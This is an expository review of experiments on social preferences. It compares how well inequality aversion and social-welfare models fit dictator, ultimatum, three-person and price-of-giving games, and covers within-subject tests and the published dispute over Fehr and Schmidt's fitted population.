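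These choices help identify δ because self-interest plays no part in them. Suppose the chooser's own payoff isn't the lowest. Moving from 400 each to 750 and 375 raises the total by 325 and lowers the lowest payoff by 25, so she prefers it if 325(1 − δ) > 25δ, which means δ is below about 0.93. Moving to 1200 and 0 raises the total by 400 and lowers the lowest payoff by 400, so she prefers it only if δ is below 0.5. Most people in these small samples therefore seem to put more weight on the lowest payoff than on the total, but more than half would accept a small reduction in the lowest payoff for a large increase in the total.

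The 46% who preferred 400 each had no money of their own at stake. Charness and Rabin infer that some of those who chose (400, 400) over (375, 750) in the two-person game also did so because they cared about the lowest payoff, even though it was their own, and not simply to keep the extra 25.

Another three-person game tested Bolton and Ockenfels's assumption that people care only about their own payoff and their share of the total. The chooser could give everyone 575, or take 600 and leave the others with 900 and 300. Her share is a third either way, so their model predicts that she takes the 600. But 54% of 24 people gave up 25 for the equal allocation. Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain this choice, since she loses 150α + 150β in utility from the inequality, which outweighs the extra 25 if α + β is above 1/6. Social-welfare preferences can also explain it, since the lowest payoff is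 275 higher when everyone gets 575. The result is therefore evidence against Bolton and Ockenfels's model but does not favour either of the other two.

### Counting the choices that fit

Charness and Rabin counted how many of the 232 choices in the two-person dictator games were consistent with each model, letting each person have their own weights within the range the model permits. Social-welfare preferences were consistent with 97% of choices, inequality aversion with 75%, self-interest with 68% and competitive preferences with 60%.

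A model that permits almost any choice will do well on this measure, so Charness and Rabin also counted only the choices for which a model allowed only one of the two options. For these choices, the predictions from social-welfare preferences were correct 87% of the time and those from inequality aversion 46%.

The gap between 87% and 46% is less impressive than it looks, because the two percentages come from different games. Social-welfare preferences allowed just one option in only two of the seven games. Those two games had 62 choices, and 54 of them fit social-welfare preferences. Of these, 36 were choices of (200, 800) over (0, 0), which self-interest predicts as well. The other 18 were choices of (400, 750) over (400, 400). As Fehr and Charness point out, someone with no concern for the other person could make that choice too, since her own payoff is the same either way.

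Inequality aversion allowed only one option in 106 choices, all from games that offered either (400, 400) or an option giving the other person 750. It correctly predicted 49 of them. The 36 choices of (200, 800) over (0, 0) are not evidence for or against it, because an inequality-averse person may choose either option, depending on her α.

An experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf, which Charness and Rabin cite, addresses the objection that helping was free. Among 108 people, 67% chose (600, 1200) over (625, 625), giving up 25 pesetas, or about 17 cents, to raise the other person's payoff from 625 to 1200. This choice requires σ above 0.04. Only 12% chose (600, 600) over (625, 1200), giving up the same amount to keep the other person from getting ahead, which requires σ below −0.04. About a third equalised payoffs when it was free, but most of them would not pay 25 pesetas to do so.

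Some of the people who equalise payoffs at no cost to themselves may be competitive rather than averse to inequality. About 11% chose (600, 400) over (600, 600), leaving the other person with less than they had themselves. People with this competitive preference would also choose (600, 600) over (600, 900). Allowing for this, Charness and Rabin put the shares at roughly 70% social-welfare preferences, 20% inequality aversion and 10% competitiveness when the chooser's own money isn't at stake. The 70% includes anyone who was indifferent and happened to pick the larger total.

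Across all of Charness and Rabin's two-person games, people took 35% of the chances to give up money in ways that only social-welfare preferences would favour, and 8% of the chances to do so in ways that only inequality aversion would favour. But price matters, and Charness and Rabin warn that acting on inequality aversion cost more, on average, in the games they had chosen.

### The estimated weights

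To estimate ρ and σ, Charness and Rabin fitted the two-person formula to 903 choices, which include the dictator games and the decisions of people whose partners had moved first. They assumed that everyone has the same weights but makes mistakes, and that people make costly mistakes less often. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

e^(γU₁) / (e^(γU₁) + e^(γU₂))

where U₁ and U₂ are the utilities of the options and γ measures how strongly people respond to a difference between them. If γ is 0, they choose at random. The log-likelihood measures the fit, and a value closer to zero is better.

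| Version, leaving out reciprocity | ρ | σ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 | −593.4 |
| Same weight ahead and behind | 0.212 | 0.212 | −574.5 |
| Weight only when behind | 0 | 0.118 | −591.5 |
| Weight only when ahead | 0.422 | 0 | −527.9 |
| Separate weights | 0.423 | −0.014 | −527.7 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from letting people care about someone poorer than themselves. With ρ at 0.42, a person who is ahead would sacrifice up to about 73 cents to bring a poorer person a dollar. In an ordinary dictator game, giving a dollar costs a full dollar, so she would keep everything.

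Estimating σ as well barely improves the fit, and the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding the reciprocity parameter moves it only to 0.02. Charness and Rabin accept that a model in which people ignore the payoff of anyone ahead of them fits as well as either rival model. Since σ/ρ = 1 − δ, a σ of zero implies δ = 1 and λ = 0.42. Taken literally, these values mean that the typical participant cares about her own payoff and that of whoever has least, but not about the total.

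But about half of the people who faced (375, 750) gave up money to raise the total, so the average weight of zero probably combines people with positive weights and people with negative ones. The fitted formula assumes that everyone has the same weights and that choices differ only through mistakes, and its predictions for some of the dictator games are far off. It predicts that about 58% of people would choose (500, 700) over (600, 300), when 33% did, and that just under half would choose (400, 750) over (400, 400), when 69% did. Charness and Rabin say that the estimates are a poor guide to how common each type of person is.

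In other data, σ is well below zero. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, put a 95% probability on the average α being between 0.302 and 0.642, or a σ between −0.64 and −0.30. Retaliation may inflate those estimates of α, but not the average of 0.27 from dictator experiments alone. Someone with α = 0.27 would accept (200, 800) rather than (0, 0), as all of Charness and Rabin's dictators did, but would never choose (375, 750) over (400, 400).

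The disagreement probably arises partly because the studies sampled different groups of people. In the five student samples that Fehr and Charness tabulate, few people were inequality-averse and 28% to 50% were altruistic, meaning that neither ρ nor σ was negative and at least one was positive. Inequality-averse people outnumbered altruists in the German and American samples of the general population, but not in the Danish one. Charness and Rabin's findings match what later researchers usually find among students.

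### The choice of games and the swapping of roles

Charness and Rabin say that their choice of games influences the fitted weights. They designed the Berkeley games after seeing the Barcelona results, and replaced two of them partway through. More chances to equalise at little or no cost would have lowered σ, and more choices like (375, 750) would have raised it. Charness and Rabin also concede that their results may be compatible with Fehr and Schmidt's claim that only about 40% of people need to be inequality-averse to explain the earlier experiments.

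The procedure raises a more serious doubt. Each participant played every game twice, once in each role and with different partners, and knew this beforehand. Charness and Rabin did not think this mattered much. *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2008) tested a related procedure, in which people choose without knowing whether they will be the dictator or the recipient. They could choose a selfish option, one that raised the total payoff at a cost to themselves, or one that lowered the total at a cost to themselves. When people were uncertain of their role, 64% of choices raised the total. When they knew their role, 69% of choices were selfish.

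Role uncertainty had an even larger effect on how Iriberri and Rey-Biel classified people. They counted 74% as having social-welfare preferences when people were uncertain of their role, but only 21% when people knew it. Destructive choices rose from 1% to 11% once people knew their role. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, since 93% of the people who took a comprehension test understood the payoffs.

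The parallel with the 2002 experiments isn't exact, because those participants knew their role in each round. But they also knew that they would depend on a stranger's choice in the other round, which may have made them think about what everyone ought to do. If swapping roles had even half the effect of uncertainty, the 70% figure for social-welfare preferences is far too high, and the fact that nobody chose (0, 0) is weaker evidence than it seems.

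Rejected ultimatum offers, which Charness and Rabin attribute to reciprocity, remain a problem for social-welfare preferences whatever the procedure. They reply that inequality aversion succeeds in the ultimatum game but predicts behavior in simpler games worse than plain self-interest does. Someone who rejects (2, 8) because of the payoffs needs σ below −1/3, and someone who prefers (375, 750) to (400, 400) needs σ above 0.067. No fixed pair of weights can describe someone who does both.

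## Equality or the total: three-person choices and changing prices

Either a dislike of inequality or a concern for the lowest payoff could explain a dictator's gift to one poorer person. With a third person, an experimenter can offer choices in which these two motives conflict. If the dictator's own payoff is the same in every option, self-interest can't explain the choice.

### Three people and a fixed payoff

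*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reported an experiment of this kind with first-year economics and business students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each student picked one of three allocations among three people, choosing as if her decision would count. The experimenters formed groups and drew lots for the roles afterwards. The payoffs were in marks, worth about 50 cents each.

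The table shows four of the menus, each with 30 choosers. The chooser's payoff comes first, followed by the other two people's payoffs. Each menu also had a third option halfway between the two shown, which the remaining students picked.

| Chooser's position | Option A | Option C | Fehr-Schmidt | Charness-Rabin | Chose A | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | (4, 14, 5) | (4, 8, 7) | C | A | 60% | 33% |
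| Richest | (12, 11, 2) | (12, 5, 4) | A | A if δ < 0.67, otherwise C | 27% | 53% |
| Middle | (12, 21, 3) | (12, 13, 5) | C | A if δ < 0.75, otherwise C | 40% | 43% |
| Middle | (8, 16, 5) | (8, 10, 1) | C | A | 70% | 3% |

In the menu where the chooser is poorest, she trails the others by 10 and 1 at (4, 14, 5), so her Fehr-Schmidt utility is 4 − α(10 + 1)/2, or 4 − 5.5α. At (4, 8, 7) it is 4 − 3.5α, which is higher for any positive α. Her own payoff and the lowest payoff are both 4 in every option, so in Charness and Rabin's model only the total matters. The total is 23 at (4, 14, 5) and 19 at (4, 8, 7), so she picks (4, 14, 5) if she puts any weight on it. Most students chose (4, 14, 5), and a third chose (4, 8, 7). Some of that third may have been competitive, since (4, 8, 7) also leaves the other two with the least money between them.

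When the chooser was richest, inequality aversion failed in a different way. Moving from (12, 11, 2) to (12, 5, 4) helps the poorest person but increases the chooser's total lead over the other two from 11 to 15. An inequality-averse chooser should refuse this move, but 53% chose (12, 5, 4). Letting the loss grow with the square of each gap doesn't explain this choice either, because the best option is then the middle one, (12, 8, 3).

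In the last menu, (8, 16, 5) gives both of the other people more than (8, 10, 1) and costs the chooser nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's formula still favours (8, 10, 1) if α is at least as large as β, because the richest person is then closer to her. One student in 30 chose (8, 10, 1). Engelmann and Strobel then made generosity costly by having students choose between (7, 16, 5), (8, 13, 3) and (9, 10, 1). Selfish and inequality-averse people should both take the 9 marks, but 77% took the 7, giving up about a dollar. In Charness and Rabin's model, any λ above 1/3 is enough to explain this.

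Charness and Rabin's model does less well at explaining how people trade the total against the lowest payoff. In one menu, 40% of students chose (12, 21, 3) over (12, 13, 5), which adds 6 to the total and takes 2 from the lowest payoff. In a similar menu with smaller sums, 40% also chose (6.4, 9.4, 2.6) over (6.4, 7.4, 3.8), which adds only 0.8 to the total and takes 1.2 from the lowest payoff. Under the model, the first choice requires δ below 0.75 and the second requires δ below 0.4, so far fewer students should have made the second. They may have looked for the option with the largest total without weighing how much larger it was.

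Engelmann and Strobel fitted one formula to the choices from all the menus. Raising the total or the lowest payoff made an option significantly more popular, and adding Fehr and Schmidt's two inequality terms barely improved the fit. When they left out the lowest payoff, inequality aversion became highly significant, which suggests that it only reflected a concern for the poorest person.

This regression is weak evidence, however. In these menus, an exact equation links the total, the chooser's own payoff and the two inequality terms, so a regression can't include all four, and the result depends on which one the researcher drops. When Mathias Erlei re-ran it, keeping the chooser's own payoff and dropping the term for being ahead, the total was no longer significant. The individual menus are better evidence, because each model's prediction for them doesn't depend on a regression.

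### Economists and everyone else

Bolton and Ockenfels replied in 2006 with experiments in which groups of three voted on allocations, and concluded that people would pay more for equality than for a larger total. Engelmann and Strobel objected that votes in those games could increase equality much more than the total payoff. Perfect equality was also always available, whereas the Berlin students could only move closer to it. An exactly equal option does seem to have a special appeal. Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found that proposers in a simplified ultimatum game made more unfair offers when the alternative was almost equal than when it was exactly equal.

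Bolton and Ockenfels also found that people voted for the larger total more often before they knew their roles. This could have affected the Berlin results, since those students didn't know their roles either. When Engelmann and Strobel assigned roles in advance, the share choosing (4, 14, 5) fell from 60% to 50%, and the share choosing (12, 21, 3) fell from 40% to 33%. Both differences could be due to chance. They are also much smaller than the effect that Iriberri and Rey-Biel found in two-person games, perhaps because helping others usually cost the Berlin students nothing.

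A more damaging reply concerned who the students were. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) repeated two of the menus in Munich and Zurich, with choosers who knew their roles from the start. Their paper, *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, appeared as a comment in the *American Economic Review* a year later. The table shows what each group did when the chooser was poorest.

| Group | People | (4, 14, 5) | (4, 11, 6) | (4, 8, 7) |
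|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (original) | 30 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| Other students, Zurich | 36 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 15% | 52% |

The original result held for economics students in all three cities but reversed for everyone else. The bank employees, who had no college education, chose much as the law and medical students did. Across the new data, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal option. Women were about 10 points more likely to choose it than men, and political views made almost no difference.

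Fehr and colleagues suggest that economics attracts people who care about the total, and that the first semester then teaches them to value the total. The Berlin students were only in their second or third week, so teaching can't explain much of their behaviour. According to Engelmann and Strobel's survey, Linda Kamas and Anne Preston found a similar difference between fields of study in an experiment, but most of it seems to have arisen because the economics students were mainly men. Gender doesn't explain the Munich and Zurich results, where economists still differed from others after Fehr and colleagues allowed for it.

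Engelmann and Strobel also point out that Charness and Rabin found strong support for social-welfare preferences at Berkeley, where the participants were not economics students. So not every group of non-economists favours equality.

Choosing (4, 8, 7) doesn't prove inequality aversion either. The chooser may care more about the poorer of the other two people, who gets 7 instead of 5, than about the richer one, who gets 8 instead of 14. Engelmann and Strobel calculate that she would have to put at least three times as much weight on the poorer person's money. That is a strong preference but a possible one, and it doesn't require her to dislike being behind.

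Fehr and colleagues suspected that people care less about the total when they see others as opponents. When economics students played an ultimatum game first, the share who chose the largest total fell by 15 percentage points when the chooser was poorest and by 25 points in the other menu. Martin von der Twer ran a similar experiment in 2005 and found a slight increase, so it isn't clear that the effect is real.

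### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving instead of the number of people. They asked 176 students in economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger. A token might be worth one point to the student if she kept it and two to the stranger if she gave it away, or the reverse, at 10 cents a point. The price of giving is the number of points she loses for each point the stranger gains. Everyone made eight decisions, with prices from 1/3 to 3, and 34 students made three more, which widened the range to between 1/4 and 4.

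The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is a test of whether any sensible utility function could produce a person's choices. If she picks A when she could have had B, she shows that she likes A at least as much as B. If she picks B on another occasion when she could have had C, she must also like A at least as much as C. Under the axiom, she must never pick C when A would have cost less than she had to spend.

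Suppose a student divides 60 tokens, each worth one point to either person, and chooses 20 points for herself and 40 for the other person, or (20, 40). She could have chosen (35, 15) with 10 tokens to spare. She then divides 40 tokens, each worth one point if she keeps it and three if she passes it. She keeps 35 and passes 5, which gives (35, 15), though (20, 40) would have taken only about 33 tokens. No utility function in which more money is better can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each allocation above the other.

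Only 18 of the 176 students violated the axiom or a stricter related one, and for all but four of those 18, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the inconsistency. The result is informative because 78% of simulated people who chose at random on the eight budgets failed the test.

Consistent choices still leave open which utility function people have. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, suppose the price of giving is p and a dictator starts with everything. Giving the other person one more point costs her p points and narrows the gap by 1 + p, so she gains if

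β(1 + p) > p, that is, if β > p/(1 + p)

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a dictator gives if β, her aversion to being ahead, exceeds a threshold that depends on the price of giving, meaning what she pays to raise the recipient's payoff by one dollar. The threshold is 0.25 at a price of 1/3, 0.5 at a price of 1 and 0.75 at a price of 3. As in the ordinary dictator game, it stays the same however much she has already given, so at any price she either gives nothing or gives until the payoffs are equal.

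The table compares this with the data. The last column uses the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed, in which 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and 30% have a β of 0.25.

| Price of giving | Tokens to divide | Passing this many makes payoffs equal | Average passed | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (34 people) | 40 | 32 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 12.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 23.0 | 20 |
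| 1/2 | 60 | 20 | 19.4 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 10 | 12.8 | 4 to 7 |
| 1/4 (34 people) | 40 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.6 |

The Fehr-Schmidt prediction is close at a price of 1, where most earlier tests of the model were done, and much too low at every other price. Choosing other values of β could raise the predictions at high prices, but it couldn't match the giving at the two lowest prices, where students passed more on average than they would have if all of them had equalised payoffs. At a price of 1/4, at least a fifth of the students must have given so much that they ended up with less than the recipient.

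An experiment in Cox and Sadiraj (2005), *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences and Introduction of a New Model*, shows the same thing more directly. Both people started with $10, and the dictator could give any whole number of dollars, which the experimenters tripled. Any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient, so an inequality-averse dictator should have given nothing, but 19 of 30 gave something. This supports a positive σ. However, Charness and Rabin's linear formula allows only gifts of $0 or $10 here, and about half the dictators chose an amount in between.

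### The CES function and three kinds of giver

Andreoni and Miller used a function that allows gifts in between, known as the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

U(x, y) = [a·xʳ + (1 − a)·yʳ]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on her own payoff, and r is at most 1. The lower r is, the more she cares about keeping the payoffs close together. If r is 1, the function is simple altruism, and if a is also 1/2, she cares only about the total. As r becomes very negative, only the lower payoff matters.

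Exactly 43% of the students fitted one of three extreme types perfectly: 40 always kept everything, 25 always made the payoffs equal, and 11 allocated the tokens to whichever person got more from them. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the closest type, 47% of all the students were selfish, 30% favoured equal payoffs and 22% favoured the total.

The students who always equalised payoffs fit Fehr and Schmidt's model if β is above 0.75, and they fit Charness and Rabin's if they care strongly about the lowest payoff. The 11 students who gave everything away when giving was cheap fit only a model in which people care about the total payoff.

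The estimated functions give sensible intermediate gifts for students who were close to a type but did not match it exactly. Those closest to equality had a = 0.65 and r = −0.35, so they would pass 38% of their tokens at a price of 1 and 43% at a price of 2. The increase partly makes up for the lower value of each token. Those closest to the total had a = 0.58 and r = 0.67, so they would pass 62% at a price of 1/2, 28% at a price of 1 and only 9% at a price of 2. Neither group suddenly switches from giving nothing to splitting equally at any price.

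But a CES function with positive weights always favours a higher payoff for the other person, so it can't explain why anyone would destroy money. Andreoni and Miller tested whether people would do so with the 34 students who made the extra decisions. Each student had a fixed division of tokens, such as 10 for herself and 130 for the other person, and chose what every token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, she got $1 and the other person got $13. Lowering the value left both with less money but shrank the gap between them.

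Her Fehr-Schmidt utility is 10v − 120αv, where v is the value of a token in cents. She should therefore set v to zero if α is above 1/12, as it is for 70% of Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population. Only 7 of the 34 students lowered the value for this division, and only one set it to zero for any division. Across all the divisions, 8 students lowered it at least once, mostly when they were behind. So some people do pay to reduce a gap that leaves them behind, but few pay nearly as much as the linear formula requires.

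Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits extended this work in 2007 with many more budgets per person, including some for three people. According to Engelmann and Strobel's survey, most participants again chose consistently, though they differed widely from one another, and a majority preferred raising the total to reducing inequality. People who favoured equality between themselves and others also tended to favour it between two other people. That fits better with a general concern for the poor than with Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people compare only themselves with others. But Fehr and Charness report that the same research group found that the general population cared more about other people than students did and put much more weight on equality, even after allowing for age.

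### Sorting people into types

Estimating a CES function rules out spite and inequality aversion from the start. In *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, Kerschbamer (2015) proposed the Equality Equivalence Test, which allows for both and doesn't assume a particular formula. A participant chooses repeatedly between an equal allocation and an unequal one, and her own payoff in the unequal one rises with each choice. The point at which she switches shows how she values the other person's payoff.

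Suppose the equal allocation is (10, 10) and the alternative is (x, 15), which puts the chooser behind. A selfish person switches when x reaches 10. Someone who accepts (9, 15) gives up $1 to help a richer person, so her σ is positive, and equal to 1/6 if 9 is exactly her switching point. Someone who switches only at 11 needs compensation for being behind, and her σ is −1/4. A second list, with alternatives such as (x, 5), gives ρ in the same way. Someone who switches at 12 gives up as much as $2 to keep the other person from falling to 5, and her ρ is 2/7.

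The test classifies people by the signs of the weights σ and ρ. Someone with one weight at zero counts as altruistic if the other weight is positive and spiteful if it is negative. This classification assumes that how much someone cares about the other person depends only on which of them is ahead. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the test to check that assumption and found that it generally holds.

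Fehr and Charness collected the results:

| Sample | People | Inequality-averse | Altruistic | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples (Austria, Germany, Poland) | 800 | 7–12% | 28–50% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Denmark, general population | 885 | 23% | 47% | 9% | 20% |
| United States, general population | 1,000 | 42% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Germany, general population, 2016 | 2,794 | 65% | 13% | 14% | 5% |
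| Germany, general population, 2018 | 2,583 | 68% | 12% | 11% | 8% |

Students are less often inequality-averse than other people and much more often selfish. Age and education may be part of the reason. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest estimated a version of Fehr and Schmidt's model on a representative Dutch sample and found that young and educated people minded being behind much less than others did.

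The categories might have shaped these results, because the test sorts everyone into types the researcher defined beforehand. Fehr, Epper, Senn and colleagues avoided this in one Danish and two Swiss studies. Participants chose from many budgets, including some on which both payoffs rose or fell together. A clustering algorithm then grouped people who behaved alike, without a preset number of groups. The same three groups appeared in each study. Among the 3,691 people in the Danish study, 37% were inequality-averse, 30% altruistic and 33% mostly selfish. In Switzerland the shares were 51%, 34% and 15% in 2017, and 46%, 31% and 24% in 2020. Spiteful people were too few and too varied to form a separate group.

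### Which model fits which people

Among students, Charness and Rabin's model describes choices between allocations better than Fehr and Schmidt's, although a large minority are selfish. In the general population, inequality aversion is the most common type in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, while the two Danish studies give conflicting results. Altruists are common enough almost everywhere that no single model describes everyone in a country.

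Both sides relied on students, which led them to err in opposite directions. Fehr and Schmidt inferred α from rejected offers. Some of those rejections were probably retaliation, which made students look far more inequality-averse than they are when nobody has made them an offer. Charness and Rabin, and Engelmann and Strobel, removed the offers and correctly found little inequality aversion among their students. But inequality aversion is unusually rare among students, especially economics students, so the finding doesn't carry over to people in general.

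The non-economists in Munich and Zurich don't fit this account neatly. More than half of the students among them chose (4, 8, 7), while the Equality Equivalence Test finds that at most 12% of students are inequality-averse. The test's samples may have included many economists, or many people who chose (4, 8, 7) may have wanted to help the poorer of the other two. If the second explanation is right, Fehr and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence of inequality aversion than it seems, and the stronger evidence comes from the general-population samples.

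But those samples don't confirm the size of Fehr and Schmidt's weights. The test counts a person as inequality-averse if she gives up even a small amount both to avoid being behind and to avoid being ahead. Splitting $10 evenly as a dictator or rejecting (2, 8) requires much larger weights, so a population could be two-thirds inequality-averse by the test's definition even if few people in it would do either.

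## The same people in several games

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 evidence came from different people in each game. They chose a distribution of α and β to fit the ultimatum game, then compared its predictions with what other participants had done in other games. Those predictions can be accurate even if the model describes no individual correctly, because the predicted number of people may split the money evenly in one game and cooperate in another without being the same people. But α and β are supposed to describe a person, so weights measured in one game should predict what that person does in the next.

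### Measuring α and β for each person

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested this with 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, none of whom studied economics. Everyone played four two-person games with £20 at stake in each. Nobody learned what the others had done until the end, when the experimenters picked one game at random and paid everyone for that game.

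To measure α, they asked each person which offers she would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game, from £0 to £20 in whole pounds. Someone who rejects £5 and accepts £6 is presumably indifferent at about £5.50. With £20 to divide and a point of indifference s, Fehr and Schmidt's condition for accepting an offer gives

α = s/(20 − 2s)

With s = 5.5, α is 0.61.

The ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5, so they replaced it with a list of 21 choices. Each was between (20, 0) and an equal allocation, which ran from (0, 0) to (20, 20). Keeping everything is worth 20 − 20β, so a person who is indifferent between (20, 0) and (x, x) has

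β = 1 − x/20

Someone who turns down (11, 11) but takes (12, 12) has a β of about 0.43.

Blanco and colleagues dropped eleven people who switched back and forth in one of the lists, leaving 61. The distribution of α was close to what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but β was rather higher, with 56% of people at 0.5 or above instead of 40%. The two weights were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03, and 23 of the 61 people had an α below their β, which Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out.

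### Right for the group, wrong for the person

In the third game, each player had £10 and could put any part of it into a common pot that paid each player 70p for every pound in it. A player whose partner contributes gains 30p by keeping back a pound and moves a pound ahead of her partner, so she should contribute nothing if β is below 0.3.

The fourth game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees her move. If both cooperate they get £14 each, and if both defect they get £10 each. A lone defector gets £17 and leaves the other with £7. If the first player cooperates, the second chooses between (14, 14) and (17, 7), so she should cooperate if her β is above 0.3. Of the 61 people, 41 had such a β. A first player who knows this and cooperates has a 67% chance of getting (14, 14) and a 33% chance of getting (7, 17), so she should cooperate if her α is below 0.52.

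| Decision | Weight that predicts it | People with that weight | People who did it | Share among people with that weight | Share among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β > 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Put nothing in the pot | β < 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first player | α < 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Return cooperation as second player | β > 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

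(The ultimatum game row leaves out two people who offered more than half.)

For offers and contributions, the number of people whose weight predicts a given choice is close to the number who made it, but a person's weight barely helps predict whether she made it. People with a β above 0.5 were only slightly more likely than others to offer half, and the difference could easily be chance. Most of those predicted to put nothing in the pot put something in. A low α made no difference to whether a first player cooperated.

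Returning cooperation was the exception. Far fewer people did it than the model predicts, but 46% of those with a high β did, compared with 20% of the rest, and the correlation with β was 0.34.

Even the model's success with groups is weaker than it looks. With only 61 people, the difference between 30 predicted cooperators and 21 actual ones isn't statistically significant, so Blanco and colleagues count this as a match. The model also allows people with a β above 0.3 to contribute or not, depending on what they expect their partner to do. If everyone had known the true spread of weights, the model predicts that nobody would have contributed, but 44 people did. It also predicts that everyone would have offered half in the ultimatum game, but only 48% did. Half was the best offer even for a selfish proposer, because these responders rejected so many lower offers.

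People's choices were still related across games. Those who returned cooperation also made higher offers (a correlation of 0.49), contributed more to the pot (0.41) and cooperated more often as first players (0.43). About a third of the participants were consistent throughout. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half their money, while eleven did none of these. The model can't explain this, because it implies that people who cooperate first have a low α, and the nine cooperators had, if anything, a higher α than the others. Blanco and colleagues suggest that such people follow a norm of cooperating and expecting others to do the same. People also tend to assume that others are like them, so those who would return cooperation are more willing to risk cooperating first.

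Fitting a single pair of weights to everyone's choices hides all of this. The best fit was α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, very close to the averages in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, 0.85 and 0.315. But the fit needed a large allowance for error. At the estimated level of error, a person choosing between two options picks the one worth £3 more to her only about 56% of the time.

### Why the weights did not carry over

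Blanco and colleagues think the formula works for groups because it can stand in for a different motive in each game. A responder who rejects £5 may be punishing a mean offer, while someone choosing from the list of equal allocations has nobody to punish or reward. The α from the first task and the β from the second would then measure different things, and neither might help much in predicting behaviour in a game where people reward cooperation. They say that fitting all their data would require one β for how a person treats passive recipients and another for how that person treats people who can respond.

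Colin Camerer had similarly proposed that whoever makes the last choice affecting a player's payoff is responsible for that player. A proposer can therefore leave the responder to look after herself, but a dictator is responsible for the recipient. This explains why β, measured with a passive recipient, did not predict offers or contributions. It doesn't explain why returning cooperation correlated with both, since the second player is plainly responsible for the first.

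Charness and Rabin's weights do no better here, because without reciprocity their model and Fehr and Schmidt's use the same formula for two people. Charness and Rabin could fairly object that they would never have inferred σ from rejections, which they regard as retaliation. Replacing the straight lines with curves would not help either, because the tests depend only on how the measures rank people.

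Sixty-one people is a small sample, but a much larger study, *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools* by Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015), raises a similar doubt. They measured α and β again in 717 people, who were students in Nottingham and Izmir or American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk. The distribution of β was similar to the earlier one, but low values of α were more common, and the median α was below the median β in all three groups.

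The same people also rated how satisfied they would be with various outcomes of imaginary disputes over money. Fehr and Schmidt had based their assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead on a 1989 study that used such ratings. In each group, between 77% and 87% of people did rate being behind as worse. But a person's ratings were only weakly related to her α in the ultimatum game, so they are poor support for an assumption about how much people will pay to avoid being behind or ahead.

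### The dispute over the fitted population

Critics had already attacked the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999. In 2005 the economist Avner Shaked sent several hundred game theorists a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*. He and Ken Binmore published a longer critique in *Experimental Economics* in 2010, and the journal printed two replies with it.

Binmore and Shaked argued that the ultimatum game leaves the weights largely undetermined, and that Fehr and Schmidt chose both the weights and the comparisons to suit the model. Results for the common pot without punishment vary widely between studies, so the fit depends on which ones are included. For the pot with punishment, Fehr and Schmidt used groups that stayed together from round to round, which cooperate more than groups of changing strangers. In three later papers on contracts, they replaced their four types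 of people with two, 60% selfish and 40% with α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked wrote that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model" to accommodate new data.

Fehr and Schmidt reply in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009) that they never claimed to have found the only population that fits, and that they had called the 1999 comparison a crude first test. They switched to two types because solving the contract games with four was very tedious, and they used the same two in all three papers. In the pot game with punishment, the model allows any level of cooperation once a group has enough people willing to punish, so lower contributions among strangers would not contradict it.

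The change of types simplified the model, but it also led to quite different predictions for the ultimatum game, from which Fehr and Schmidt started. A responder with α = 2 rejects anything below 40% of the sum, so 40% of the later population would refuse an offer of 35%, compared with only 10% of the 1999 population. The predictions differ even though both populations have the same share of people with a β of 0.6.

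Fehr and Schmidt's stronger defence is that some predictions hold for any population. Competing proposers bid away the whole sum however much weight they put on inequality. In one of the contract papers, employers could either pay a generous wage in advance and hope for effort, or announce a voluntary bonus and decide afterwards whether to pay it. Fehr and Schmidt show that the model favours bonus contracts regardless of how many people are fair-minded, and employers offered them 88% of the time. Average effort was 5.2, close to the predicted 5.4. But the average bonus was 10.4, well above the predicted 6.2, and some employers paid a bonus for a given level of effort one time but not another. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the model predicts individuals less well, and compare it to the theory of competitive markets, which assumes perfectly rational and selfish people and still predicts prices.

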